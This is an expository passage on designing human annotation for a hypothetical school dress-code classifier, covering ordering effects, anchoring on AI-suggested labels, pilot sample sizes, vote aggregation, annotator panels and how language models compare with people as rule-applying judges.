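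In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn looked for dependence between neighbouring labels in three existing datasets. They found that one label can make the same label either more or less likely for the next item. In rating tasks, a poor item could pull the next score up or down. A developer therefore can't fix the problem with a standard correction for contrast.

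Showing each annotator the items in a different random order is a better solution. Any effect of the previous photograph then falls on different outfits for different people and mostly averages out. Random ordering conflicts with active learning, in which the model selects the next items for people to label, usually those expected to improve it most. Beck advises weighing the savings from active learning against the bias that a non-random order may introduce.

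Shuffling the photographs does not remove the effect of which photographs are in the collection. If a school fills its labelling job with beach photographs to get enough violations, an ordinary short skirt may look modest to labellers wherever it appears in the sequence. The job should therefore include some photographs in the same proportions as those the software will process at the school gate.

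### Examples in the instructions

Most labelling instructions include a few worked examples, which can settle questions that the written definition leaves open. In their tutorial, Kern and colleagues showed annotators a tweet that objected to a sports team's racist name by quoting it, and told them to label it as offensive language but not hate speech. Someone else could reasonably have called it neither. Because every annotator saw the tutorial, this decision may have affected the labels of every similar tweet in the collection.

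Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, measured how often patterns in the examples given to paid workers reappeared in the questions those workers wrote. They examined the instructions for 14 datasets that test language understanding and identified the word pattern that most examples in each set shared. On average, 73% of the examples followed the pattern, and so did about 61% of the workers' questions. In one dataset on how long events last, every example began with "how long", as did 88% of the test questions.

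To check whether the match arose only because the examples were typical of the task ("how long" is a natural way to ask about duration), the team asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. With examples, 68% of the questions about duration used "how long", compared with 38% without. For the other task, 32% of the questions asked for a name in the same way as the examples, compared with 8% without. The group was small, but the differences are large, and the 38% rate without examples suggests that only part of the pattern came naturally.

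The copying also affected test scores. Parmar and colleagues trained models on the full data from seven of the collections. Smaller models averaged 56.4 out of 100 on questions that followed the pattern and 52.4 on questions that did not. For larger models, the gap was 1.4 points.

These workers were writing text, so they could easily copy phrases from the examples. Annotators who give a verdict have no phrase to copy, but examples could still affect what they look for. If a school illustrates dress code violations only with short skirts, annotators may look at hemlines and miss the slogan on a shirt. Showing at least one violation for each banned feature, along with permitted outfits that come close, would be safer.

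Parmar and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random selection of examples from a large and varied pool. This works for a dataset meant to cover all the ways of asking a question, but is less suitable for a dress code, because the school wants everyone to apply one standard and people who see different examples could learn different standards. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed shared guidelines raised agreement. The school could keep a fixed set of examples for decisions it has deliberately made, such as whether a small logo counts as an image, and vary the rest.

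### Telling annotators about the writer

Instructions can also include facts about the person who wrote an item. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English were associated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in that dialect or by people who identified as African American. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites similar work by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

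Sap and colleagues then told some annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English. These annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweet had not changed, so at least part of the bias came from how people read it.

If annotators label fewer tweets offensive after learning about the dialect, their labels are not necessarily better. They may realise that a word they would take as an insult is ordinary or friendly among the dialect's speakers. But they may also excuse a tweet that really is abusive because they don't want to seem prejudiced. An experimenter could separate these effects by including tweets that speakers of the dialect consider abusive. If the note about dialect only corrects misreadings, the labels for those tweets should stay the same.

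Whether annotators should have such information depends on what the system can detect from its input. A moderator who sees a user's other posts can often recognise a dialect, and a classifier may detect it from the text. But if a school tells annotators that a pupil wears a long coat for religious reasons, and the software's input shows only the coat, the labels will reflect a fact that the model cannot infer.

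### Suggested labels

To save time, some developers have a language model label each item first and ask people to review its answers. Experiments suggest that reviewers disagree with the model less often than they would if they labelled the items without seeing its answers. Psychologists call this anchoring, a pull towards the first answer a person sees.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how AI suggestions affect human labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. The main task used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote with whichever of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. One group worked without suggestions. The others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, either as a plain list, as a list marked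 as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

When five people chose themes without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of them chose about 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When they saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the presentation. All five agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its themes without suggestions and 38% with highlighted ones. Reviewing suggestions took longer on average than working without them, although the reviewers also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

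The suggestions changed what a reader would conclude from the conversations. People working alone found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, but they found 19 with a plain list of suggestions.

The suggestions also raised GPT-4's apparent quality. The team scored it with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of right labels that it finds. The same output scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had reviewed GPT-4's suggestions.

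Some of the suggestions may have been good, since people considering 20 themes on their own probably overlooked some that applied. The experiment has no independent right answers, so it cannot show how much of the change was improvement. Whether or not the labels improved, a higher score is uninformative if it rose because the system's own suggestions changed the labels used to score it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a task with right answers, which was to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves and planted errors. People caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, but just 31% of those they could recognise only by applying the written rules on what counts as a valid figure. Dress code verdicts also depend on applying a rule, so reviewers might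 miss many of a model's mistakes there too. Some of the difference may be because the tables with rule-based errors were harder, and since everyone saw suggested figures, the experiment cannot show how people would have done without them.

Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others did, as expected from the survey research on avoiding extra work. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). People who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Neither a bonus for the most accurate 10% nor showing people three wrong suggestions at the start made a meaningful difference.

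Anchoring matters most when the model is harsher than people. Suppose annotators working alone would find violations in 20 outfits out of 100, and a model suggests those 20 and 15 more. If reviewers accept 12 of the extra 15, the labels contain 32 violations, and any system trained on them inherits most of the model's harshness, even though the labels are recorded as human judgments. The school should at least collect its test labels from people who haven't seen the model's suggestions. For training labels, it could ask reviewers for a verdict first, then show them the model's answer only if it differs.

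### A pilot of two wordings

A small randomised trial can show whether a design choice affects the labels before the school pays for thousands of them. For example, the school might be deciding between "Does this outfit break the dress code?" and "Does the dress code allow this outfit?", counting "no" to the second as a violation. It would want to detect a difference such as 20% violations with one wording and 30% with the other.

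For two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of independent labels per wording is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the wordings do not differ. The 0.84 gives the pilot 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With 0.20 and 0.30, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 labels per wording. Smaller differences require many more labels. Detecting a difference between 20% and 25% takes about 1,090 per wording.

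"Independent" here means one label per person. When a strict annotator labels 20 outfits, the 20 answers share that strictness and carry less information than answers from 20 people. To allow for this, the school multiplies *n* by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of labels per person and ρ is the share of variation in labels that comes from differences between people. Eckman and colleagues put that share at 3% for their tweets. *Bias in the Loop* used a design effect of 1.25 in its planning, with ten tables per person, which implies nearly the same share.

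Verdicts on clothes may vary more. If people's violation rates typically differ from the average by 20 points, as in the rough calculation for the dress-code experiment, ρ is about 0.2. The table shows what each wording would then need:

| Labels per person | If ρ is 0.03 | If ρ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 people | 290 people |
| 10 | 37 people, 370 labels | 82 people, 820 labels |
| 20 | 23 people, 460 labels | 70 people, 1,400 labels |
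| 50 | 15 people, 750 labels | 63 people, 3,150 labels |

Asking each person for 50 labels instead of 20 saves few people and more than doubles the labels if ρ is high. Fifteen people per wording would also be risky even if ρ is low, because one or two unusual annotators could decide the result. Seventy people with 20 labels each is a sensible choice for a school that doesn't know its ρ. The pilot could then run as follows:

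1. Draw 140 outfits at random from the kind of photographs that the software will judge, so that ten people per wording can label each one.
2. Write down in advance which difference would matter and how to test for it.
3. Recruit 140 people for one advertised task, and let a computer assign each of them to a wording after they accept. This prevents people from choosing the version they prefer.
4. Keep the dress code, examples, pay and number of clicks identical, and shuffle the outfits separately for each person.
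5. Calculate each person's violation rate, and compare the 70 rates for one wording with the 70 for the other. This treats people, and not labels, as the independent units.
6. Read the outfits on which the two groups differed most, and ask a few annotators to explain their answers.

If ρ is 0.2, the measured difference will have a margin of error of about 7 points. A measured gap of 3 points would therefore be compatible with a true difference anywhere from −4 to 10 points, so the school should not conclude that the wordings are interchangeable.

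A clear gap between the results from two wordings shows that the wording matters, but not which version is right. If teachers will act on the answer to "Does this outfit break the dress code?", the school should ask annotators that question, even if the other wording produces higher agreement or a violation rate the head teacher prefers. If the school has no reason to prefer either wording, it can give each one to half of its annotators and record who answered which.

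## Collecting verdicts and combining them into labels

Once a school has decided whose judgment its dress-code software should match and how to word the question, it has to collect the verdicts and turn them into labels. A sensible procedure has six steps, some supported by much better evidence than others.

| Step | In the dress-code job | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show the real rule | Annotators read the whole code | Experiment |
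| 2. Describe the setting and what follows from a violation | "Ordinary school days, ages 11 to 16; a first violation means a note home" | Mostly a recommendation |
| 3. Ask for the verdict | "Does this outfit break the dress code?" with the answers yes, no, unclear and "an exception applies" | Experiment for the direct question; the two extra answers are a recommendation |
| 4. Ask for the reasons and the clause | "Which clause decided it, and what in the picture made you choose it?" | A very small experiment on another task |
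| 5. Review disagreements | A group discusses the outfits that split the annotators | Experiment on other tasks |
| 6. Amend the guidelines | Add a line on how large a logo must be to count as an image | Experiment on other tasks |

Steps 1 and 3 have the best support. In the dress-code experiment, models trained on direct verdicts under a visible rule predicted other people's verdicts better than models trained on factual answers. The evidence for step 2 is indirect and comes mainly from jurors, who wanted more certainty for more serious crimes. There seems to be no experiment showing that annotators who know the true penalty give verdicts closer to those of the teachers who impose it.

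Balagopalan and colleagues tested the order of steps 3 and 4 and found that it made no significant difference. Asking for the verdict first is closer to the human judgment the software will replace, since a teacher at the school gate doesn't fill in a checklist before deciding.

### Answers other than yes and no

Sometimes an annotator can't reach a verdict, perhaps because a desk covers the hem or the dress code doesn't specify whether leggings count as shorts. Forcing a yes or no hides both problems. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) distinguishes two results. "Cannot say" means that the annotators agree nobody could tell, for example when the answer depends on who is speaking. "No consensus" means that they disagreed and could not settle on an answer. More context may resolve a "cannot say", while a "no consensus" may need a decision about the rule.

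The answer "An exception applies" is for cases like the guide dog. For example, a pupil might wear a charity ribbon with printed text on a day when the school asked everyone to wear one. This answer counts as "no violation", but the school can collect the exceptions and decide which to write into the code.

The school also needs to decide in advance how to count "unclear". Suppose 8 of 20 annotators find a violation, 6 find none and 6 choose "unclear". Violations make up 57% of the clear verdicts but only 40% of all the answers, so with a threshold of half, the case is labelled a violation only if the "unclear" answers are left out. Counting all 20 answers is the more cautious choice if the label could lead to a punishment.

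### Recording the clause

*Let Guidelines Guide You* proposes guideline-centred annotation, a way to trace each label back to the guideline behind it. Annotators see a list of criteria but not the categories, and they pick the criteria that fit each item. A table that the researchers wrote beforehand then converts each criterion into a category. If the researchers later want different categories, they can change the table and keep the annotators' work.

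The researchers tried this with four annotators, who sorted sentences from news articles into subjective and objective ones using 12 criteria. One pair chose the category directly and the other pair chose criteria. Both pairs labelled the same 200 sentences, in two batches of 100:

| | Choosing categories | Choosing criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the category, first batch (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
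| Agreement on the category, second batch | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Time per batch | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

Choosing criteria took longer but showed the disagreements more clearly. The annotators who chose criteria differed on 115 sentences, but in 66 of these both choices led to the same category, so comparing only the categories would have counted them as agreement. The annotators who chose categories reported that they consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

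A trained model can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. The researchers trained one to match social media comments with criteria for sexism. It correctly flagged 788 of the 970 sexist comments in the test set but picked the wrong criterion for 423 of those.

Hiding the categories from annotators is a drawback for a dress code. Annotators who match outfits to criteria without knowing that a match means a violation are giving factual answers, which were harsher than verdicts in the dress-code experiment. *Let Guidelines Guide You* warns against asking for the category and the criterion together, because annotators may choose a category and then look for a criterion to fit it. This is less of a problem for a school that wants verdicts, since people often judge first and justify afterwards. The school can ask for both if it treats the criterion as the annotator's justification and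 not as an independent observation of the picture.

### Keeping conclusions out of the facts

In *NORA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) test how well AI systems choose a reasonable action in everyday scenes. They built their labelling protocol around the difference between reasons that another person can check, such as "the hem ends above mid-thigh", and reasons that only repeat the verdict, such as "it's inappropriate".

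Annotators watched about five seconds of video from a wearable camera. They wrote down 5 to 10 visible facts, avoiding words such as "rude" and "irresponsible". They linked the facts to reasons, such as safety or privacy, and marked each reason as one that the wearer must, should or may consider. Next they noted any missing information that could change the decision, and listed at least three reasonable actions and one to avoid. They watched what the wearer actually did only after these steps, and then revised their answers if necessary.

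Two people independently annotated each of 20 clips. Their agreement was 0.82 on the facts and 0.91 on the reasons, but 0.61 on the best action. People can evidently notice the same things and accept the same reasons but still weigh them differently. Li and colleagues had no comparison group that mixed facts with conclusions, so their study doesn't establish that keeping them apart improves agreement.

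The protocol took 30 to 45 minutes per clip. One setting of the dress-code experiment had 40,000 verdicts, which would take 20,000 hours even at half an hour each. A school could use the full protocol on a few dozen difficult outfits while it drafts its guidelines. For the rest, it could just ask annotators to name something visible in the picture.

### Who should judge

Crowd workers are cheap and easy to recruit, trained moderators know the policy, and people subject to a rule know what its words mean in daily life. All participants in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a study of practitioners, reported having to decide how to select annotators, by far the biggest decision in managing them.

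Annotators can disagree even when they know the definition of what they are labelling. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites research in which people familiar with the definition of hate speech reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.38. It also cites a study in which African American and LGBTQ annotators found online comments more toxic than annotators from neither group did. A panel with no members of the groups that comments target may therefore judge those comments more leniently than members of those groups would.

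Experts also cost more. For *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on false statements in medical text, researchers paid general practitioners $130 an hour to settle disputed labels. Pay for the project's own part-time annotators started at just over $18 an hour.

A mixed panel avoids relying on one kind of person. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz et al. (2026) recruited five each of educators, psychologists, communication experts, adolescents and parents of adolescents to recognise attempts at social influence. A school could combine teachers, parents and pupils, but it would have to decide how many of each. Suppose 75% of teachers and 25% of pupils think that an outfit breaks the dress code. A panel of eight teachers and four pupils would on average split 7 to 5 in favour of a violation. With four teachers and eight pupils, the average split would be 7 to 5 against.

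*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of making the panel an explicit setting of a classifier. Its model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. A developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury by gender, race and political affiliation. The program then draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and combines those ratings. It repeats this with 100 juries so that the result does not depend on a single draw.

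Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse the juries of 16. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, who were 74% white. The juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose decisions were reversed, and 37.2% of the time on the others.

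The new panels probably did not cause all the reversals. The jury model predicted the ratings of ordinary panels from the dataset more accurately than the standard classifier, so some decisions would have differed even with the same panel. The verdicts were also predictions, made without any juror reading the comments, and they are likely to be weakest for groups with few annotators in the dataset. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and they recommend publishing the make-up of every jury.

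Researchers still disclose little about how they prepare annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 labelling tasks in research papers on language technology. The papers described recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks but training for only 18.7%, and released guidelines for 34.1%. Some researchers may have trained their annotators without mentioning it, but a school that borrows a dataset has no way of knowing. Balagopalan and colleagues want dataset producers to publish the exact labelling prompts and state which kinds of judgment the labels suit.

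### Discussing disagreements

Annotators should vote before they talk to each other, so that the school knows what each of them thought independently. Discussion can then help with outfits they disagreed on because of a difference of opinion, but not with those where the picture doesn't show a detail they need, such as the hem.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested remedies for the two problems separately. They measured ambiguity, meaning that individual annotators are unsure, and disagreement, meaning that annotators give different answers. For ambiguous items they added context, such as the surrounding conversation. For items with high disagreement, they had a group deliberate and used the discussion to write new guidelines. In the worst 10% of items for each problem, the scores fell as follows:

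| Task | Ambiguity, after adding context | Disagreement, after adding the new guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two words are | Down 21.4% | Down 22.2% |
| Rating how toxic a comment is | Down 25.7% | Down 11.2% |

Part of these falls may be regression to the mean, because items with extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again. Chen and Zhang also found that adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2.06% for words and 3.54% for comments. They then simulated a system that chose the remedy according to the problem. It reduced both ambiguity and disagreement among the items it treated, but the reduction was not statistically significant once they included the untreated items.

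The annotators in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* used a simpler method. Each labelled the samples alone, then looked at the majority's answers and flagged any they disagreed with. The group discussed the flagged samples and usually reached a consensus. However, consensus doesn't show that the final label is better, and seeing the majority's answer could discourage a lone annotator from disagreeing, much as a model's suggested label influences reviewers.

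A school could reduce this pressure by using the discussion to improve the code and leaving the original votes unchanged. If the group decides that a small logo is not an image, the school adds that to the guidelines and has new annotators judge the affected outfits.

### How many labels each item needs

Suppose a share *p* of all suitable annotators would find a violation in an outfit. The share in a random panel of *n* people will differ from *p* by chance, typically by about one standard error:

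standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

| Annotators | Opinion evenly split | 90% would give the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points | 17 points |
| 5 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 10 | 16 points | 9 points |
| 20 | 11 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 3 points |

Three annotators are too few for close cases. If 60% of suitable people would find a violation, a majority of a three-person panel will find one only 65% of the time, compared with about 83% for a panel of 21. Beyond this size, each extra person adds little. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) measured how polarised annotators were in several datasets and found that the estimates improved only marginally after 20 annotators per item.

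Research on comparing models gives mixed advice about how many ratings to collect per item. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), telling two models apart by their average error required at least 25 annotators per item, even with 1,000 items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which accounts for the fact that the same people usually rate many items, also recommends more annotators per item. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of competing systems were more stable with one rating per document than with half as many documents and two ratings for each.

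These results are compatible because the best way to spend a labelling budget depends on what the developer wants to measure. Suppose a school can afford 2,000 labels, about half of all verdicts are "violation", and the share of annotators who find a violation has a standard deviation of 30 points across outfits. Collecting one label for each of 2,000 outfits estimates the overall violation rate with a standard error of about 1.1 points. Collecting 20 labels for each of 100 outfits raises the standard error to about 3.1 points, because 100 outfits may not be typical of the rest, but only this approach shows how far people disagree about a particular outfit. The 2024 simulations fit this pattern. More annotators per item helped most when the researchers measured average error, while more items helped most when they counted how often one model beat the other.

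For training, a few labels on each of many outfits may be enough, because the network learns from similar pictures. The test set needs more labels per outfit, since the school will use it to judge the software on close cases. To save money, the school could begin with five annotators per test picture and add 15 more whenever the five disagree. If opinion is evenly split, five people will all agree only one time in 16, compared with one time in four for three people.

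More labels reduce only the luck of the draw. A hundred crowd workers will not reveal what pupils think.

### When every annotator has a different reason

Suppose three annotators answer the factual questions about an outfit, and each ticks a different banned feature:

| | High skin exposure | Text or image | Short shorts or skirt | Implied verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | Yes | No | No | Violation |
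| Annotator B | No | Yes | No | Violation |
| Annotator C | No | No | Yes | Violation |
| Majority | No | No | No | ? |

The school finds a violation by three votes to none if it applies the code to each person's answers and then counts the verdicts, but it finds no violation if it first takes a majority vote on each feature and then applies the code.

Courts with several judges face a similar problem, which legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox. The idea goes back to *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986). *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives a common version, in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points. Another thinks the contract was valid but nobody broke it, and the third thinks the defendant broke it but it was invalid. Two of the three judges accept each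 point, but only one finds the defendant liable. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) note that in such cases the court's choice of voting method determines the outcome.

List and Pettit first treated the problem mathematically in 2002. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) describes the dilemma they saw. A group can vote on the separate points and draw the conclusion collectively, or each member can draw a conclusion and the group can vote on those. In the contract case, the first method would lead to a finding of liability, although only one of the three judges had reached that conclusion.

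The direction of the effect depends on the rule. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that when a rule requires several conditions together, any conclusion a majority accepts directly will also pass a vote on each condition. Voting on each condition separately can therefore add findings of liability but not remove them. Under the dress code, one feature is enough for a violation. A majority that ticks "short skirt" is also a majority for a violation, but most people can find a violation without a majority agreeing on any one feature, so voting feature by feature can only remove violations.

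Balagopalan and colleagues applied each code to each annotator's answers separately, which finds more violations under rules of this kind than voting on each feature first. In the earlier example, where 10% of answers were independent mistakes, this method found a violation 27% of the time. If 20 annotators voted on each feature instead, the outfit would almost always pass, because only about two of them would tick any given feature.

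Feature votes help remove scattered mistakes like these, but they can also discard a sound judgment. If an outfit has a lowish neckline, a small logo and a shortish skirt, annotators A, B and C may each reasonably object to a different borderline feature. Each objection would then be outvoted, and the outfit would be labelled as having no violation even though all three annotators found one.

Asking annotators directly for verdicts avoids having to infer them, but it can still leave the reason for a verdict unclear. Three annotators may all find a violation but each cite a different clause, and the school will still have to tell the pupil which part of the dress code the outfit broke. The school could let the software act only on outfits like those for which most annotators found a violation and most also cited the same clause, and have a teacher decide the others.

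### Majority, unanimity or all the votes

With direct verdicts from 20 people, the school can record the majority's answer, require unanimity for a violation, or keep all the votes:

| People who find a violation | Majority label | Label if violations require unanimity | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Violation | Violation | 100% |
| 19 | Violation | No violation | 95% |
| 11 | Violation | No violation | 55% |
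| 9 | No violation | No violation | 45% |

A majority label treats an item with 19 votes the same as one with 11, but separates 11 from 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It can also make a classifier look better than it is. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity task in which a classifier scored 0.95 against single combined labels, but 0.73 when the scoring accounted for annotators who disagreed. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

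Requiring unanimity protects people from doubtful accusations, and Balagopalan and colleagues mention unanimous juries as one way legal systems settle disagreement. But annotators vote alone instead of talking until they agree, as jurors do, so one careless click can decide the label. The standard also gets stricter as the panel grows. If each annotator has a 95% chance of finding a violation, three will be unanimous 86% of the time and 20 only 36% of the time. A school that wants strong agreement would do better to require a fixed share, such as 80%.

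Keeping all the votes preserves the most information. Several participants in *Data Annotation as Measurement* believed some of their items were truly ambiguous but still needed a single label for the next stage of their work. They could store every vote and calculate a single label only when they need it, using whatever verdict threshold suits the use. The record should also show which group each annotator belongs to, because a violation share of 50% could mean that teachers and pupils are each evenly divided, or that all the teachers disagree with all the pupils.

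### One right answer or several

Combining votes makes most sense if annotators are all trying to find the same answer and sometimes miss it. If they hold different but defensible views, a majority label silences some of them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapted a statistical model from survey research to tell these situations apart. For annotator *i* judging item *j* on occasion *t*, the tendency to give the correct label is

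Y\*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

μⱼ is the item's true answer and βⱼ is its difficulty. ρᵢ is the annotator's lasting tendency to get things right or wrong, and σᵢⱼₜ covers passing influences such as tiredness. Another formula turns the total into a probability. To allow for several legitimate answers, Chew and colleagues replace μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the annotator's stable reading of that item.

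When each person gives only one verdict, researchers cannot tell whether a teacher who alone finds a violation sincerely sees one or made a mistake, such as pressing the wrong button. Chew and colleagues therefore used a dataset whose labels had been checked by the people who gave them. Four annotators had read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, under blinded conditions, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense.

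The test measures what these 7,710 approvals and rejections depended on. A typical label had about a 90% chance of approval. The last column shows how far this falls when one source of variation is one standard deviation less favourable than average:

| Source of variation | Variance | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| How strict the judge is | 1.16 | 76% |
| How difficult the item is | 0.94 | 78% |
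| How well a particular labeller and judge match | 0.23 | 86% |
| Who gave the label | 0.02 | 89% |

If the task has one shared answer, items should account for most of the variation, because some are hard for everybody. If it has several, most of the variation should come from the labellers and from particular pairs of people who understand each other's reasoning. Chew and colleagues conclude that this task is closer to having several answers, and other results from the same data give some support. When annotators judged their own earlier labels, their odds of rejecting one were about a third lower for ambiguous items, so they seem to have stood by readings that others did not share.

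The approval figures support the conclusion less well. Difficult items account for four times as much variation as matching pairs, and the labellers account for almost none. Chew and colleagues expect a different pattern when there are several answers. The largest source of variation, the judge's strictness, may only mean that some people approve nearly everything. In four of the 16 pairings, people judge their own work, and they may favour their own reasoning even when they don't know it is theirs. Four annotators are also too few to measure differences between people precisely. Chew and colleagues caution that two people may match because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

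A school could run a better version with a dozen teachers and 100 outfits. Each teacher would give verdicts with reasons and, some weeks later, judge a shuffled selection of colleagues' verdicts without seeing the names. If approval of a verdict depends mainly on the outfit, clearer photographs or a clearer code should help, and a majority label is reasonable. If it depends mainly on which teacher is judging which colleague, the staff probably read the code in different ways, and a majority label would hide that. The test can't show whether both readings are acceptable. Even if two groups of teachers each apply "high skin exposure" consistently but differently, the school may decide that its code should have only one meaning.

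## Using language models as annotators and judges

A school that cannot afford twenty annotators per outfit could give a language model its dress code and photographs of the outfits, and ask which ones break the code. It could use the model as an annotator, training a smaller classifier on its answers, or as a judge, acting on the answers directly. In both cases it matters whether the model applies the code as people would. Experiments suggest that models respond to a rule's wording and purpose much as people do, but they can be considerably harsher or more lenient than people, depending on the model, the task and the prompt.

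### Wording and purpose

People consider a rule's purpose as well as its text, which is why a third of those with time to think excused cases like a guide dog in a restaurant that bans dogs. Nunes and colleagues tested 13 language models on similar stories. The original stories were online, so a model might have learned the published answers during training. To address this, the researchers also wrote matching stories after developers had trained the first four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2).

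In both the old and new stories, all four models gave higher ratings for rule-breaking when someone violated a rule's text and when someone defeated its purpose. The researchers had meant the two sets of stories to be equivalent, but people gave the text slightly less weight in the new ones. All four models shifted in the same direction, which memorised answers cannot easily explain.

Four newer, cheaper models gave similar results under four sets of instructions, whichever direction the answer scale ran. Nunes and colleagues averaged the ratings for each version of each story and correlated them with people's averages. Half of the correlations were above 0.9, and the lowest was 0.775.

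A high correlation means that the model and people rank the cases similarly, but they may still find different numbers of violations. A model that rated every case one point higher than people did would have a perfect correlation. Another experiment in the paper used yes-or-no answers, which show such differences. The table compares the answers of two models told to reflect for 15 seconds with those of people who had to wait that long. The last column applies these rates to the earlier example of a job with 50 cases like the guide dog and 10 like the pet monkey.

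| | "Violation" in cases like the guide dog | "Violation" in cases like the monkey | Violations in the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 26% | 36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 49% | 40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98% | 24% | 51 |

A program that checked only the text, ignoring purpose, would find 50 violations, and Claude 3 Opus would find about as many. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments are closer to people's overall, although it finds nearly twice as many violations among the monkeys.

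Both models date from 2024. The paper's last experiment tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Text and purpose again affected every model's verdicts, and for most models extra effort made no detectable difference. Claude Sonnet 5 relied slightly less on the text at higher effort, whereas people rely on it more when they have time to think. Paying for longer reasoning therefore may not bring a model's verdicts closer to those of a school's teachers.

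Models' ratings also vary less than people's. In the first experiment, people's ratings of the same case had a standard deviation of 1.16 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the models. Nunes and colleagues had already adjusted each model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to match the human spread as closely as they could. The difference in spread was statistically significant for only two of the four models, but the newer models in the second experiment also varied less than people.

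Asking one model 20 times can therefore produce much less disagreement than asking 20 people. In cases like the guide dog, about 13 of 20 people would vote for a violation, while Claude 3 Opus would do so 19 or 20 times out of 20. A classifier trained on the model's votes would learn to treat such cases as clear violations. If the school punished pupils only when at least 80% of the votes were for a violation, the pupil in a case like this would be punished under the model's votes but not under the people's.

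### Law and sympathy

In one experiment, GPT-4o followed the law more closely than human judges did. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave it a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, varying whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but the defendant's portrayal did not. The 31 US federal judges who had taken part in the same experiment earlier were swayed by sympathy instead, while law students had responded much like the model. Posner and Saran also tried prompting GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge, without success.

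A later experiment tested GPT-5 and 61 federal judges on choice of law, which means deciding which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases and the judges in 52%. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture by Posner, adds that the judges' decisions were inconsistent and sometimes contained errors of fact or law.

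Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the conflict between following a legal rule and doing justice in the particular case. In six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The human participants balanced law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law and disregarded the law when instructed to decide by justice.

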